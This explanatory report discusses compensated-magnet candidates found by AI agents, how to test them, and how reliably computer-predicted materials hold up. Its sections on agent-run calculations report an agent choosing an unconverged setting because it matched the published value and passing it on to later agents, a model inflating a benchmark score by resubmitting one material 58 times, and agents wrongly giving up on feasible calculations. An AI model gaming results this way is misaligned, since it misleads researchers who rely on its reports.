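Oxygen attacks V2+, the ion that makes the coupling so strong. Miller notes that oxidation in air lowered the 1995 compound's ordering temperature from 315 K to 115 K. Oxygen probably removes electrons most easily from the top of the filled band, so oxidation would alter the states that are supposed to carry a current of holes.

Schart and colleagues describe every known room-temperature molecular magnet as highly air-sensitive. Miller's 372 K compound seems to be at least a partial exception. Its ordering temperature did not change after 106 hours in air and another 20 in pure oxygen, although this may only mean that the interior of the grains had not reacted. It also has a different composition from KV[Cr(CN)6], so the result doesn't carry over. Anyone who remakes the 1999 crystals would be wise to keep them under an inert gas and check the vanadium before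 every measurement.

### How to test the spin sorting

Researchers could make a new sample by starting from Holmes and Girolami's recipe, perhaps with a solvent like the one Schart and colleagues used, to leave fewer empty sites. Chemical analysis would give the ratio of chromium to vanadium, and X-ray absorption would show how much vanadium had oxidised. Infrared light would quickly show whether any cyanide groups had turned around, because groups that all point the same way absorb at a single sharp frequency and turned ones add a second. Measuring the saturation magnetisation at about 5 K would then show how completely the magnetic moments cancel.

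Neutron diffraction could confirm the opposed moments, as it did for the chromium compound. As with YBaMnFeO5, separating the magnetic signal from that of the atoms requires a measurement above the ordering temperature, which is 376 K for KV[Cr(CN)6]. Heating the compound past that might drive out its water and change the crystal. Replacing ordinary water with heavy water would reduce the background.

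X-ray magnetic circular dichroism can measure each metal separately. It compares how strongly a sample absorbs X-rays with opposite circular polarisations, at energies particular to one element. ESRF's *High-temperature molecular magnetism unlocked with X-ray dichroism* (2025) reports that vanadium and molybdenum moments measured this way pointed in opposite directions in a Prussian blue analogue.

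As in photoemission, regions with opposite order cancel each other's signals, and a magnetic field can align these regions only if they have a net moment. A slightly imperfect sample, such as the caesium compound, which has a net moment of 0.2 Bohr magnetons, may therefore be easier to test than a perfect one.

Measuring light absorption would give the band gap, as for YBaMnFeO5. *Understanding and Tuning the Electronic Properties of Prussian Blue Analogues* reports calculated gaps from close to 0 to more than 4 eV across the family, and optical measurements on nine of the materials agreed with the calculations. This agreement is a good reason to expect the agents' value for KV[Cr(CN)6] to be roughly right.

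Circularly polarised light can give a first indication of the spins, because a magnet with split bands absorbs the two circular polarisations differently even when its net moment is zero. Chemists have already grown transparent vanadium-chromium cyanide films electrochemically, and one still showed a magnetic memory effect in polarised light at 270 K. They could grow a series of films with compositions approaching one chromium atom per vanadium atom. If the net moment fell towards zero while the optical signal stayed strong, the signal would have to come from the difference between the sublattices.

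A direct test would measure the spin of the electrons. Spin-resolved photoemission could do this for the filled band, but a poorly conducting film would become charged as it lost electrons. Passing a current into a non-magnetic channel, as Mencos and colleagues did with Mn5Si3, would be even harder. Removing a little potassium would dope the film with holes, since each lost potassium ion turns one V2+ into V3+. But the holes might be localized on individual vanadium atoms and hop between them only slowly.

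## How did the agents do the search, and what did people do?

In the announcement for Vals AI, Geby Jaff wrote that "a team of AI agents and I" designed one magnet and found the other. The goal came from Guo and colleagues, and more than 90 agents worked on it for three days.

### How far electron counting narrows the search

Some candidates can be ruled out without simulation. Suppose a crystal contains two different magnetic metals, one with a charge of 2+ and the other with 3+, as in both of Vals AI's candidates. The ten metals from scandium to zinc give 90 such pairs. If each atom keeps as many spins unpaired as possible, the two metals have equal, non-zero spin moments in only 17 pairs. Guo and colleagues' rule against orbital moments allows a metal with six neighbours to have only three, five or eight d electrons, which leaves three pairs.

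| Metal with charge 2+ | Metal with charge 3+ | d electrons on each | Unpaired electrons on each | Candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanadium | Chromium | 3 | 3 | KV[Cr(CN)6] |
| Manganese | Iron | 5 | 5 | YBaMnFeO5 |
| Nickel | Copper | 8 | 2 | None |

Copper rarely takes a charge of 3+, so the only practical pairs are the two in the candidates. (The metals in YBaMnFeO5 have only five neighbours, but five d electrons satisfy the rule in any surroundings.) The agents may have reached the candidates another way, and other charges would allow more pairs. Still, by this count, anyone following Guo and colleagues' rule had few metals to choose from.

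Choosing the crystal is harder. It has to hold the two metals in separate sets of sites, give them the right charges and link them closely enough for strong exchange. Chemists solved this for vanadium and chromium in 1999, so the agents could find KV[Cr(CN)6] by searching the literature. For YBaMnFeO5, only the structure was already known. Each possible compound can be tested separately, so many agents can easily share a search like this.

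### How an agent runs a calculation

Ordinary simulation programs, such as VASP or Quantum ESPRESSO, solve the equations of DFT. A language model writes the instructions for these programs and reads their output.

The agent first writes a structure file, which gives the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit and the position of every atom in it. For YBaMnFeO5, it could take the published structure of YBaMn2O5 and replace every second manganese atom with iron. It then writes an input file that sets the functional, the value of U, the starting direction of each atom's moment and how finely the program samples the electrons' momenta. It submits the job, usually to a shared cluster of computers. If the job crashes or the energy doesn't settle, the agent looks for the cause in the output, changes the input and tries again. Otherwise it extracts the results and decides what to calculate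 next.

*MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026) describes a single agent that does all this by writing Python code. At each step it writes where it is in the project, a plan, the code and a short summary, in that order. The order matters because a language model bases each word on the ones before it. Starting with its place in the project helps the agent keep track of the goal. The summary comes after the code, so it describes the code the agent wrote, which may differ from the plan.

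A project that runs for days produces more text than a model can take in at once. Zhang and Yakobson found that agents first forget file names and settings, then lose track of where they are, and may eventually restart the whole project. MatClaw therefore keeps its full history on disk, along with a database of results and a file of lessons that the researcher can edit while the agent runs.

Small coding errors also accumulate. In Zhang and Yakobson's tests, models working from memory got 5% to 30% of questions about the software wrong, depending on the type of task. Letting them look up the software's source code raised their accuracy to about 99% per step. Over 50 steps, an error rate of 5% leaves an 8% chance of no mistakes, while a rate of 1% leaves a 61% chance. Agents can repair many of their mistakes, but they have to notice them first.

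Other systems divide the work among several agents. In DREAMS, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2025, a supervisor directs separate agents for the DFT calculations, the computing jobs and the convergence tests, which check that finer settings wouldn't change the answer. They all share a memory. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a team of agents that runs complex simulations from start to finish. The aim is to make a powerful method available to many more scientists.

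A team of 90 agents doesn't require specialised software either. *Claude Opus 4.8 advertises its uncertainty* describes how, in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, Claude can plan a large task, give parts of it to tens or hundreds of agents at once and check their results. Jaff's agents may have been organised differently.

### When a finished calculation is wrong

Agents can now complete routine calculations fairly reliably. Huang (2026), in *From Experiments to Expertise*, tested the open-source platform QMatSuite by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 calculate the structures and bands of 135 materials. The agent finished 115 and ran out of time on the other 20. It completed all the simple metals, but only 62% to 65% of the two hardest groups, topological insulators and layered transition-metal compounds. The calculated sizes of the repeating units differed from experiment by 1% on average.

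But a calculation can finish without justifying the conclusion. In the QMatSuite test, five materials that should have had a band gap came out as metals, including cobalt oxide and LaMnO3, a manganese perovskite. Huang attributes this to known failings of the functional, not to the agent. The same error in a search for compensated semiconductors would rule out good candidates, so choosing a suitable method matters as much as getting the program to run. Jaff's agents used PBE+U and HSE06, which reduce this error.

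Programs can also go wrong without an error message. Huang asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to calculate the anomalous Hall conductivity of iron, which measures the sideways current that its magnetism produces. The answer kept coming out as zero, and the agent took 14 attempts and about three hours to find the cause. One stage of the calculation treats iron as non-magnetic unless the input file specifies a starting magnetisation, even though the previous stage has already found the magnetic state.

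A zero moment is obviously wrong for iron, but the same error would be harder to spot in a compensated magnet. If the program silently treated YBaMnFeO5 as non-magnetic, it would report a net moment of zero, which is the result the agents were looking for. An agent therefore has to check the moment on each atom and whether the bands are split. Both of Vals AI's candidates have a calculated spin window, which a non-magnetic calculation couldn't produce, so this error can't explain them.

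Aiming for a particular answer can also mislead an agent. Huang repeated the iron calculation twice, each time giving a fresh agent the notes from earlier runs. The error relative to the published value fell from 47% to 13% and then to 3%. But the third agent got its best result partly by choosing a setting whose result happened to match the published value, although the calculation hadn't converged. It then recommended that setting to later agents.

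The same model found the mistake when Huang asked it to review the notes in a separate session. It saw that the recommended setting was an outlier and that higher values gave stable results, so it marked the advice as out of date. But in all six later sessions on iron, agents copied the setting from the record of the best result and ignored the warning. When an agent with the corrected notes moved on to nickel, which had no earlier result to copy, it chose a sound setting and came within 1% of the published value.

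No spin window had been published for YBaMnFeO5, so the agents could not have matched one by accident. But they knew what result they were looking for, so it helps that HSE06 has no U value they could have adjusted to get it.

### Reproducing 111 published papers

The largest test of this kind of work used published results. In *Towards grounded autonomous research* (2026), Huang gave Claude Opus 4.6 agents 111 papers from 2010 to 2024 that were based on Quantum ESPRESSO. For each paper, a new agent read the full text, wrote a plan, ran the calculations and compared its results with the published ones. Each agent had roughly two to four hours and a workstation with about 12 processor cores.

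The agents tried to reproduce 571 numerical claims. They came within 5% of the published value for 76% of these and within 10% for 83%, with a median difference of 0.9%. In about nine papers out of ten, they reproduced at least the qualitative results. These figures somewhat overstate how well the agents did, because the agents chose which claims were feasible and the scoring left out the rest. They had also seen each published number before trying to reproduce it. A search for new materials has no published values to aim for, so its error rate could well be higher.

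In early runs, agents also often gave up on calculations because they wrongly decided that Quantum ESPRESSO couldn't do them. Two short text files fixed this, one on the program's commands and the other on choosing its input data for each element. Agents then tried to calculate vibrations for 29% of the same 15 papers, up from 15%.

The agents also raised substantive concerns about the methods in 42% of the papers, though Huang hadn't asked them to look for such problems. In a single layer of tungsten disulphide, for example, one agent calculated a spin splitting of 429 meV, which is closer to the experimental values of 400 to 410 meV than the 571 meV reported in the paper.

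Of the 88 concerns, 86 emerged only after the agent had run a calculation, so people who only read the announcement would probably miss most errors of this kind. Jaff's release of the calculations and code is particularly useful because rerunning the calculations gives people a much better chance of finding these errors.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment in a different field, where agents were also good at checking work when they could run the code. For twelve weeks, 936 agents wrote studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work, but they produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

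The agents are still weak at reading graphs. Huang looked at 61 sessions of the reproduction study and found none in which an agent opened a figure it had made, noticed a problem and redrew it. Agents also missed important differences between band plots, even when told to compare them. The width of a spin window should therefore come from the calculated energies rather than from a plot.

### Two agents and one transistor paper

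Huang then gave agents more time with a single paper. Pizzi and colleagues had calculated in 2016 that transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony would meet the industry's targets even with gates only 5 nanometres long. One agent listed 14 concerns about the physics before running anything, and tested several of them in just over two hours. It expected a larger band gap to make the transistor switch more sharply. When an HSE06 calculation showed the opposite, the agent recorded that it had been wrong.

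A second agent checked this work, ran further calculations and wrote a six-page comment formatted as a journal article. It concluded that the paper's result holds at 7 nanometres, is marginal at 6 and fails at 5. The original calculation had left out the electrical resistance where the metal contacts meet the transistor. At 5 nanometres, the device could tolerate only 31 ohm-micrometres, and the best contacts to such thin materials have resistances of about 50 to 800.

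The journal's referees had raised 21 concerns, but not this one. The second check was useful because the first agent had overstated its case and made an arithmetic error. If Jaff's agents checked one another in a similar way, the results would be more credible, though agents running on the same model may miss the same errors.

### What three days allow

Ninety agents working nonstop for three days would have had 6,480 hours in total. That is enough for 1,600 to 3,200 studies of the size Huang set, at two to four hours each. Jaff's team almost certainly ran fewer, because HSE06 calculations take much longer than those with simpler functionals.

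Processors probably limited the search more than the number of agents did. The first iron run with QMatSuite took 6.2 hours, but the language model spent only 43 minutes of that reasoning, and most of the rest went on running programs. Adding agents therefore speeds up a search only while there are enough processors for their jobs. Sharing what they learn also helps, since otherwise each of 90 agents could spend three hours discovering the same undocumented default.

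### What people still contribute

People set the direction in all of these projects. Huang chose the transistor paper, wrote the agents' instructions, and spent about a week repairing an old simulation program with an agent before the unsupervised work could begin. In the experiment Maier describes, people provided the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit the studies. Jaff adopted a published goal and took responsibility for the result by signing the announcement.

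Specialists also know things they rarely write down. Zhang and Yakobson found that their agent wrote code reliably but often misjudged how long to run a simulation or to let it settle before taking measurements. It did better after reading relevant papers or receiving a few rules from an expert. The same knowledge matters in the Monte Carlo simulations used to find an ordering temperature. If the block of atoms doesn't have time to settle at each temperature, the peak in its heat capacity can appear in the wrong place.

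Judging whether a material can be made is also difficult. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests models on finding electrical insulators that conduct heat well, for use in stacked chips. Seven models found an average of 1.3 to 4.0 new materials per run by calculation, but only one material from all the models had a plausible synthesis route. Claude Opus 5, the closest of the seven to the model Jaff used, found 3.4 per run, none with a plausible route. It is similarly hard to judge whether the checkerboard in YBaMnFeO5 can be made.

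### Does finding a new property in a known compound count as a discovery?

By 6 October, the announcement had 289 points and 192 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, according to Actu Alt Plus. Biologists had already disputed Anthropic's claim that its Claude agents had made a first scientific discovery, MIT Technology Review reported in late September. They considered the pattern the agents had found to be routine work.

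A sceptic could make the same complaint about KV[Cr(CN)6]. The main facts about its magnetism had been published by 1999, and Guo and colleagues had since explained what to look for. On this view, the agents applied a known method to a known compound, and they have no measurement to confirm the result.

The argument for calling it a discovery is that people can know a compound without knowing what it can do. Chemists had known magnesium diboride since the 1950s, but nobody realised that it was a superconductor until Jun Akimitsu's group announced it in 2001. Physicists rightly count that as a discovery. Girolami's group regarded the cancellation in a one-to-one compound as a drawback, and the people looking for compensated semiconductors worked in a different field. For 27 years, a fairly ordinary calculation could have connected the two lines of work. Seeing that the calculation was worth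 doing is a real contribution, even if each step looks easy afterwards.

The agents' work on KV[Cr(CN)6] still lacks an experimental measurement like the one Akimitsu's group made of superconductivity in magnesium diboride. Their prediction that the material sorts spins is useful, and it would become the discovery of a new property if an experiment confirmed it.

YBaMnFeO5 has a stronger claim to being a new compound, though Jaff qualified that claim with "as far as we could find". An old thesis or a paper that describes it under a different formula could still turn up, and a close relative, LaBaFeMnO5, is already known. Jaff's title rightly calls both materials candidates.

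## How often do materials predicted by computer hold up in the laboratory?

No overall success rate exists, because chemists have tried to make only a tiny share of the materials that computers have predicted. According to *From prediction to realization*, a review of the field, AI has identified millions of stable structures, and researchers have made only several hundred of them. Researchers usually try to make the most promising ones, and most of those form. Predictions of a material's properties are less reliable. The most closely studied magnetic prediction, for ruthenium dioxide, seems to be wrong for pure crystals but may be right for some very thin films.

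### Candidates that exist only on a computer

Researchers reject most candidates before trying to make them. Osama (2026), in *AI Uses Crystal Symmetry to Find New Antiferromagnets for Spintronics*, describes SG-CDVAE, a program that generates crystal structures using symmetry rules. It produced about 110,000 structures, and screening cut these to 80 highly symmetric antiferromagnets. Four of the 80 passed calculations of their stability against vibrations and against breaking up into other compounds. All four were still only predictions in June 2026.

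Rejecting structures on a computer takes little effort, so four out of 110,000 isn't a bad sign. Finding a way to make the remaining materials is harder. In Material Discovery Bench, Discovered Materials asks language models for a recipe with every material they propose. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 4.0 computed discoveries per run. Thin-film specialists wrote the marking criteria, and another language model applied them. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 80 recipes, 65 had critical flaws, 14 could be tried but were unlikely to work, and one was plausible. Critical flaws also appeared in 96% of Claude Opus 5's recipes and all 43 of Kimi K3's.

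Most of the rejected recipes had no reasonable way to form the intended crystal. The benchmark's design may contribute to this, because its listed criteria don't include a comparison with competing compounds. They require a material to conduct heat well, have stable vibrations and meet limits on its stiffness and its response to electric fields. A material with a bad recipe may still be possible to make, since a chemist might find a better recipe. Discovered Materials is now trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe.

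### Superconductors that reached the laboratory

Superconductors carry current without resistance below a critical temperature. They make a good test of prediction because the effect is easy to recognise once a sample exists.

The SuperC consortium predicted superconductivity in YRu3B2 by combining machine learning with DFT. Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues then made that compound and LuRu3B2, which has lutetium in place of yttrium (*Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*, 2025). They melted the elements together in an electric arc and checked the structure with X-rays. Magnetic, thermal and electrical measurements all showed superconductivity, at 0.81 K for the yttrium compound and 0.95 K for the lutetium one. A separate group's *YRu3B2* (2025) also describes the yttrium compound as a superconductor.

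The consortium had at first passed over LuRu3B2 because its calculated vibrations looked slightly unstable. A stability test can therefore reject a material that chemists can make, as well as accept one they can't.

Chang (2026), in *Can Alibaba’s AI transform superconducting materials discovery?*, reports an announcement by Alibaba's research institute, Damo Academy, that its AI agent Elements Claw had found four new superconductors. In the underlying paper, *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, Li, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe how they synthesised all four, checked their structures and measured their critical temperatures. They also made two close relatives, HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8, which became superconducting at 5.9 K and 5.7 K.

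| Compound | Predicted critical temperature | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YRu3B2 | 3.37 K | 0.81 K |
| LuRu3B2 | 1.88 K | 0.95 K |
| Zr3ScRe8 | Above 9 K | 6.5 K |
| HfZrRe4 | Above 4 K | 5.9 K |
| Zr4VRe7 | No figure given | 3.5 K |
| Hf21Re25 | Above 4 K | 2.5 K |

The prediction for Zr2VRe3 failed. The compound formed as intended, but only about 0.3% of the sample behaved as a superconductor, compared with more than 70% for Zr4VRe7. Li and colleagues blame magnetic vanadium atoms, whose effect on superconductivity was missing from the calculations used to train their model. They also tried to make HfZrRe, which the agent had rejected as unstable, and it separated into a mixture of other phases as expected.

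The high success rate of six out of seven doesn't carry over to the agent's other 68,000 candidates, because all seven compounds combine rhenium with zirconium or hafnium, a family that already contained several known superconductors. In an earlier, broader check, Li and colleagues compared the agent's predictions with published results for 543 compounds. Of those with a predicted critical temperature above 15 K, 72% were superconductors, compared with 16% of those in the lowest range of predictions.

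Like KV[Cr(CN)6], Hf21Re25 was a known compound for which an agent predicted an unrecorded property, but Li and colleagues went on to measure it.

The SuperC predictions were too high by factors of two and four, partly because critical temperature is extremely sensitive to how strongly electrons interact with the crystal's vibrations. For YRu3B2, Albu Mustaf and colleagues calculated an interaction strength of 0.477 but inferred 0.44 from their measurements. In the standard formula, that 8% difference raises the critical temperature by about 60%. An 8% error in a magnet's exchange strength changes its ordering temperature by only 8%.

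### Ruthenium dioxide

Ruthenium dioxide (RuO2) is a closer parallel to Vals AI's candidates, because theorists predicted that it too would have zero net magnetic moment and bands split by spin. It was the first material they proposed as an altermagnet, according to *Exploring altermagnetism in RuO2* by Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026). The calculated splitting was about 1.4 eV. Berlijn and colleagues had already reported evidence in 2017 that the compound was magnetic at room temperature. They found a weak neutron diffraction peak where they expected none from the crystal structure alone, and inferred that each ruthenium atom had a moment of about 0.05 Bohr magnetons.

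Experiments with muons contradicted this. Muons are short-lived particles whose spins turn in any magnetic field inside a crystal, so they can detect very small moments. *Symmetry-driven spin splitting in altermagnets* gives the limits that two groups set for bulk crystals, about 0.0005 and 0.0001 Bohr magnetons per ruthenium atom, both at least a hundred times smaller than the neutron value.

The early signals also have other explanations. Neutrons that scatter twice inside the crystal can produce a peak where the 2017 one appeared. X-rays had shown a peak in the same position, but *Emergence of Unconventional Magnetic Order in Strain‐Engineered RuO2/TiO2 Superlattices* notes that uneven charge distribution in the crystal can produce that peak without magnetism.

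Mavani, He and Tsymbal (2026), in *Conditions for Altermagnetism in RuO2*, list more than a dozen experiments on bulk crystals and find that most favour a non-magnetic state. They give most weight to a measurement of how a crystal's magnetic response oscillates in a strong magnetic field. These oscillations depend on the crystal's electronic bands, and they matched calculations for non-magnetic RuO2 but not for an altermagnet.

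#### Why calculations could give either answer

The magnetic and non-magnetic states of RuO2 have nearly the same energy. *Altermagnetism from the viewpoint of chemistry* (2026) cites a high-accuracy calculation in which the non-magnetic state is lower by only about 23 meV per formula unit. A small change in the method can therefore change which state is predicted to be more stable.

The choice of U alone can make RuO2 magnetic in a calculation. Mavani and colleagues found that bulk RuO2 is non-magnetic in plain PBE and becomes an altermagnet only when U exceeds 1 eV. At 1.25 eV, the moment on each ruthenium atom jumps to about 0.7 Bohr magnetons, 14 times what even the neutron study had found. They consider such a U too large for this compound, because its electrons move freely and repel one another only weakly.

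An experiment also failed to confirm a later prediction about RuO2. Calculations suggested that removing some electrons would make it an altermagnet, so experimenters replaced some of the ruthenium with chromium. The resulting holes stayed close to the chromium atoms and produced small magnetic clusters instead of magnetic order throughout the crystal.

#### Why films disagree with crystals and with one another

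A thin film takes on the atomic spacing of the crystal it grows on. One common surface of titanium dioxide squeezes RuO2 by 4.7% in one direction and stretches it by 2.3% in another. Once the film is thicker than about 4 nanometres, it starts to return to its natural spacing. Choi and colleagues report signs of magnetism below 15 K in the sideways Hall voltage of a fully strained film 1.7 nanometres thick, but none in a partly relaxed film 9.1 nanometres thick. Two laboratories can therefore both report results for "RuO2 on titanium dioxide" after measuring films in quite different states.

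Crystal orientation also matters. On some substrates, RuO2 grows in regions that face different ways. An altermagnet's spin sorting depends on direction, so the signals from these regions can cancel.

In September 2025, a Japanese team reported avoiding this problem by growing RuO2 on sapphire so that the whole film had one orientation (He, Wen and colleagues, *Evidence for single variant in altermagnetic RuO2(101) thin films*). They compared how strongly the film absorbed X-rays polarised in different directions and concluded that its magnetic moments were opposed. When they added a ferromagnetic layer, the resistance depended on the direction of the spins, as they expected for an altermagnet. Tohoku University's *A New Magnetic Material for the AI Era* (2025) attributes the earlier disagreement partly to the difficulty of making high-quality samples.

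#### What the results of 2026 add

The newer work makes the September 2025 result look less secure. *Absence of magnetic order in epitaxial RuO2 revealed by X-ray linear dichroism* (2026) used the same kind of X-ray comparison on other RuO2 films and reached the opposite conclusion. The signal hardly changed with temperature and didn't depend on the direction of the magnetic field in which the film had cooled. Magnetic order should have made it vary with both, so the signal probably came from the shape of the crystal. These films were grown on titanium dioxide and the earlier ones on sapphire, so the new result doesn't directly refute the old one.

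*Surface-Localized Magnetic Order in RuO2 Thin Films Revealed by Low-Energy Muon Probes* (2025) gives more direct evidence about the sapphire films. It used muons to examine films 30 and 33 nanometres thick at different depths and found magnetism only within about 10 nanometres of the surface. One of the films had the same substrate and orientation as the Japanese team's. Mavani and colleagues also calculated that a film of this kind should be non-magnetic unless U exceeds 1 eV. They assumed that the film matches the sapphire perfectly, which would strain it by about 6%, but a real film may relax.

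Theorists still disagree about what makes some films magnetic. Liang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving the Magnetic Ground-State Controversy in RuO2*, argue that defects are the deciding factor. In their simulations, the cleanest crystals order magnetically only below 3 to 5 K, while films with many missing atoms do so at 300 to 400 K. But their model's average error is 14 meV per atom, nearly twice the disputed energy difference of about 8 meV per atom. Mavani and colleagues found instead that strain matters most and that missing ruthenium atoms can even weaken the magnetism. Strain has stronger experimental support, since the same material gains and loses its magnetic signals as its thickness changes.

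Even if a strained RuO2 film is magnetic, it may not be an altermagnet. For a film in one orientation on titanium dioxide, Mavani and colleagues calculated moments of 0.48 and −0.36 Bohr magnetons on the two kinds of ruthenium atom. The strain breaks the symmetry that would make these moments cancel, which leaves a ferrimagnet. The prediction that RuO2 is an altermagnet has failed for the pure bulk material but remains open for thin strained films.

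Other altermagnets have held up better. Liang and colleagues applied their model to chromium antimonide, an altermagnet that experiments have confirmed, and found one magnetic state clearly lower in energy than the rest. A large energy difference like this makes a prediction much more trustworthy.

### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known argument about computer-predicted materials was over whether they were new. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days from 58 predicted targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the compounds was new. In about two thirds of the cases, they thought the product was a known compound in which two elements shared the same sites at random, whereas the prediction had given each element its own sites.

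In *Author Correction* (January 2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab's team reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, leaving four inconclusive. They explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction software, not necessarily to science. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended result as 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%. This is probably the most useful success rate available for making predicted compounds, although it doesn't measure whether those compounds have useful properties.

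Laboratories now rely less on automatic analysis. To identify a product, software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated X-ray pattern matches the measured one. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) explains that a wrong model can score well on the usual measure of this match and a correct one poorly, so experts also inspect the plotted pattern by eye. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a collection of 1,035 A-Lab samples, experts checked the automatic results, redid faulty ones by hand and graded the reliability of each.

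### Which failures could affect the two candidates

| Cause of failure | YBaMnFeO5 | KV[Cr(CN)6] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other compounds form instead | Possible | Unlikely, chemists have made it |
| Atoms are disordered | Main risk | Smaller risk, from missing units or flipped cyanide groups |
| Magnetic order is wrong | Possible | Unlikely |
| Material is already known | Possible, in a disordered form | Known since 1999 |
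| Predicted property is missing or weak | Possible | Main risk |

Equal amounts of YBaMn2O5 and YBaFe2O5, which both exist, contain the same atoms in the same proportions as YBaMnFeO5. If the two together have lower energy than the manganese-iron checkerboard, a sample could separate into them, much as HfZrRe separated.

The two known compounds could also blend into a single crystal with manganese and iron at random sites. By Leeman and colleagues' reasoning, this would be a mixture of known compounds, not a new one. They argue that when only the ordering of the atoms makes a material new, researchers must show that the atoms are ordered. A robotic laboratory that relied on X-rays could easily record a disordered sample as a success, because X-rays scatter from electrons, and Mn2+ and Fe3+ have the same number of them.

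The atoms in RuO2 may have no magnetic moments at all. Neither candidate is likely to have this problem, because Mn2+ and Fe3+ normally have five unpaired electrons each, and the magnetic order of KV[Cr(CN)6] has been measured. For YBaMnFeO5, it is uncertain how the moments are arranged. As with RuO2, one faint diffraction peak wouldn't settle this, and a second method, such as muon measurements, would make the result much more reliable. Strain should do less harm than in RuO2, because the zero total moment of both candidates depends on the whole-number rule and not on symmetry.

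It is hard to check whether a material is already known. The A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project, which contains no disordered compounds (those in which different elements share the same atomic sites). The lab counted a material as new if a second database didn't include it, but that database also lacks many disordered compounds. A search for earlier reports of YBaMnFeO5 therefore has to include papers on YBaMn2O5 with any share of its manganese replaced by iron. Automatic checks can also miss duplicates. In one Material Discovery Bench run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating units, and the software counted each submission as new.

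For KV[Cr(CN)6], the most relevant failure is Zr2VRe3, which had the right crystal structure but not the predicted property. Real crystals of the cyanide could likewise lack the spin window if water or defects, which a calculation for a perfect crystal leaves out, add states of the wrong spin. An error in the window's width would matter less if the calculated window were wide. If the real window were half the calculated width, the number of wrong-spin electrons at room temperature would be about 0.7% of the number of right-spin electrons for a calculated window of 260 meV, and 15% for one of 100 meV.

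## Could either material store data?

A memory cell must hold one of two states, and the chip must be able to change and read that state. *Altermagnetic spintronics* (Jungwirth, Sinova and colleagues, 2025) reviews how MRAM cells do this with ferromagnets and what would change with magnets that have no net moment. The paper is mainly about altermagnets, but much of its reasoning also applies to Luttinger-compensated magnets.

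An MRAM cell reads its state by passing a small current through a tunnel junction, whose resistance can be several times higher in one state than in the other. To write, it passes a larger current through the same junction. The junction's fixed layer polarises the electrons, which transfer their spin to the other layer and turn its magnetisation. Reversing the current turns the magnetisation the other way. In a newer design, the writing current runs through a strip of heavy metal beside the layer being switched. Spin-orbit coupling in the strip drives electrons of one spin into that layer, so the writing current doesn't have to cross the junction.

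Manufacturers suppress the stray field with extra magnetic layers, which a magnet with no net moment might not need.

### Holding a state

In YBaMnFeO5, a 1 could be manganese up and iron down, and a 0 the reverse. To get from one to the other, the moments have to turn through directions that the crystal disfavours, which costs an energy E. Heat occasionally supplies that energy by chance, so a bit lasts for an average time of

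t = t₀ exp(E/kT)

where t₀ is roughly the time between attempts. For a ferromagnet t₀ is about a nanosecond, and a lifetime of ten years requires an E of about 40 kT, or 1.0 eV at room temperature. If a compensated magnet makes attempts a thousand times more often, it needs about 47 kT, or 1.2 eV. In a bit 20 nanometres square and 5 thick, that comes to about 0.07 meV per formula unit for YBaMnFeO5 and 0.17 meV for KV[Cr(CN)6].

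These energies are small, but the candidates could still fall short of them. A crystal's preference for one direction comes largely from the orbital motion of its electrons, and Guo and colleagues' rule selects atoms with almost no orbital moment. The cyanide has a further disadvantage if its crystal is cubic, because its moments could then turn through other, equally favourable directions. A larger bit would keep its data longer but take up more room.

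Outside magnetic fields are much less of a threat. Suppose the cyanide bit had a leftover magnetic moment of 0.04 Bohr magnetons per formula unit, about the value Schart and colleagues measured in their chromium compound. A fridge magnet's field of 0.01 tesla would change the energy of the whole bit by less than 1 meV.

### Reading the state

Reversing every moment gives spin-up electrons the energies that spin-down electrons had before. The spin splitting therefore changes sign:

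Δ(k) becomes −Δ(k)

In an ordinary antiferromagnet, Δ is zero, so the reversal changes nothing. In YBaMnFeO5, the electrons at the top of the filled band would still belong mostly to manganese after the reversal, but their spin would be down instead of up. A current of holes would switch from one spin to the other, although the net moment is zero in both states.

A second magnetic layer with a fixed direction could turn this difference into a change in resistance. A formula that Michel Jullière published in 1975 estimates the change in a tunnel junction as

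2P₁P₂/(1 − P₁P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the spin polarisations of the two layers. The table assumes 50% for the fixed layer.

| Spin polarisation of the compensated magnet | Change in resistance |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 86% (YBaMnFeO5 with 7% of its atoms misplaced) | 151% |
| 96% (perfect crystal with a 100 meV window) | 185% |

Even a fairly disordered film could therefore give a readable signal, if the rest of the junction worked well. Jungwirth and colleagues report that experimenters have already used tunnel junctions to read compensated magnets, and have switched such magnets electrically. Those magnets were compounds of manganese with metals such as tin or platinum, and their magnetic moments don't lie along a single line.

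### The Mn5Si3 experiment

On 28 October 2026, *Nature* published an experiment in which Mencos and colleagues sent spins out of Mn5Si3, a manganese-silicon compound with no detectable net magnetic moment. An earlier version of the paper, *Direct demonstration of time-reversal-symmetry-breaking spin injection from a compensated magnet* (Mencos, Badura and colleagues, 2025), describes the device. A 200-nanometre-wide strip of Mn5Si3 touches a copper channel. A strip of permalloy, a ferromagnetic alloy of nickel and iron, crosses the channel 300 nanometres away and detects the spins.

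The current passes from the Mn5Si3 into the copper and leaves at the end away from the permalloy detector. Only spins diffuse towards the detector, where they produce a voltage that depends on whether they point along the permalloy's magnetisation or against it.

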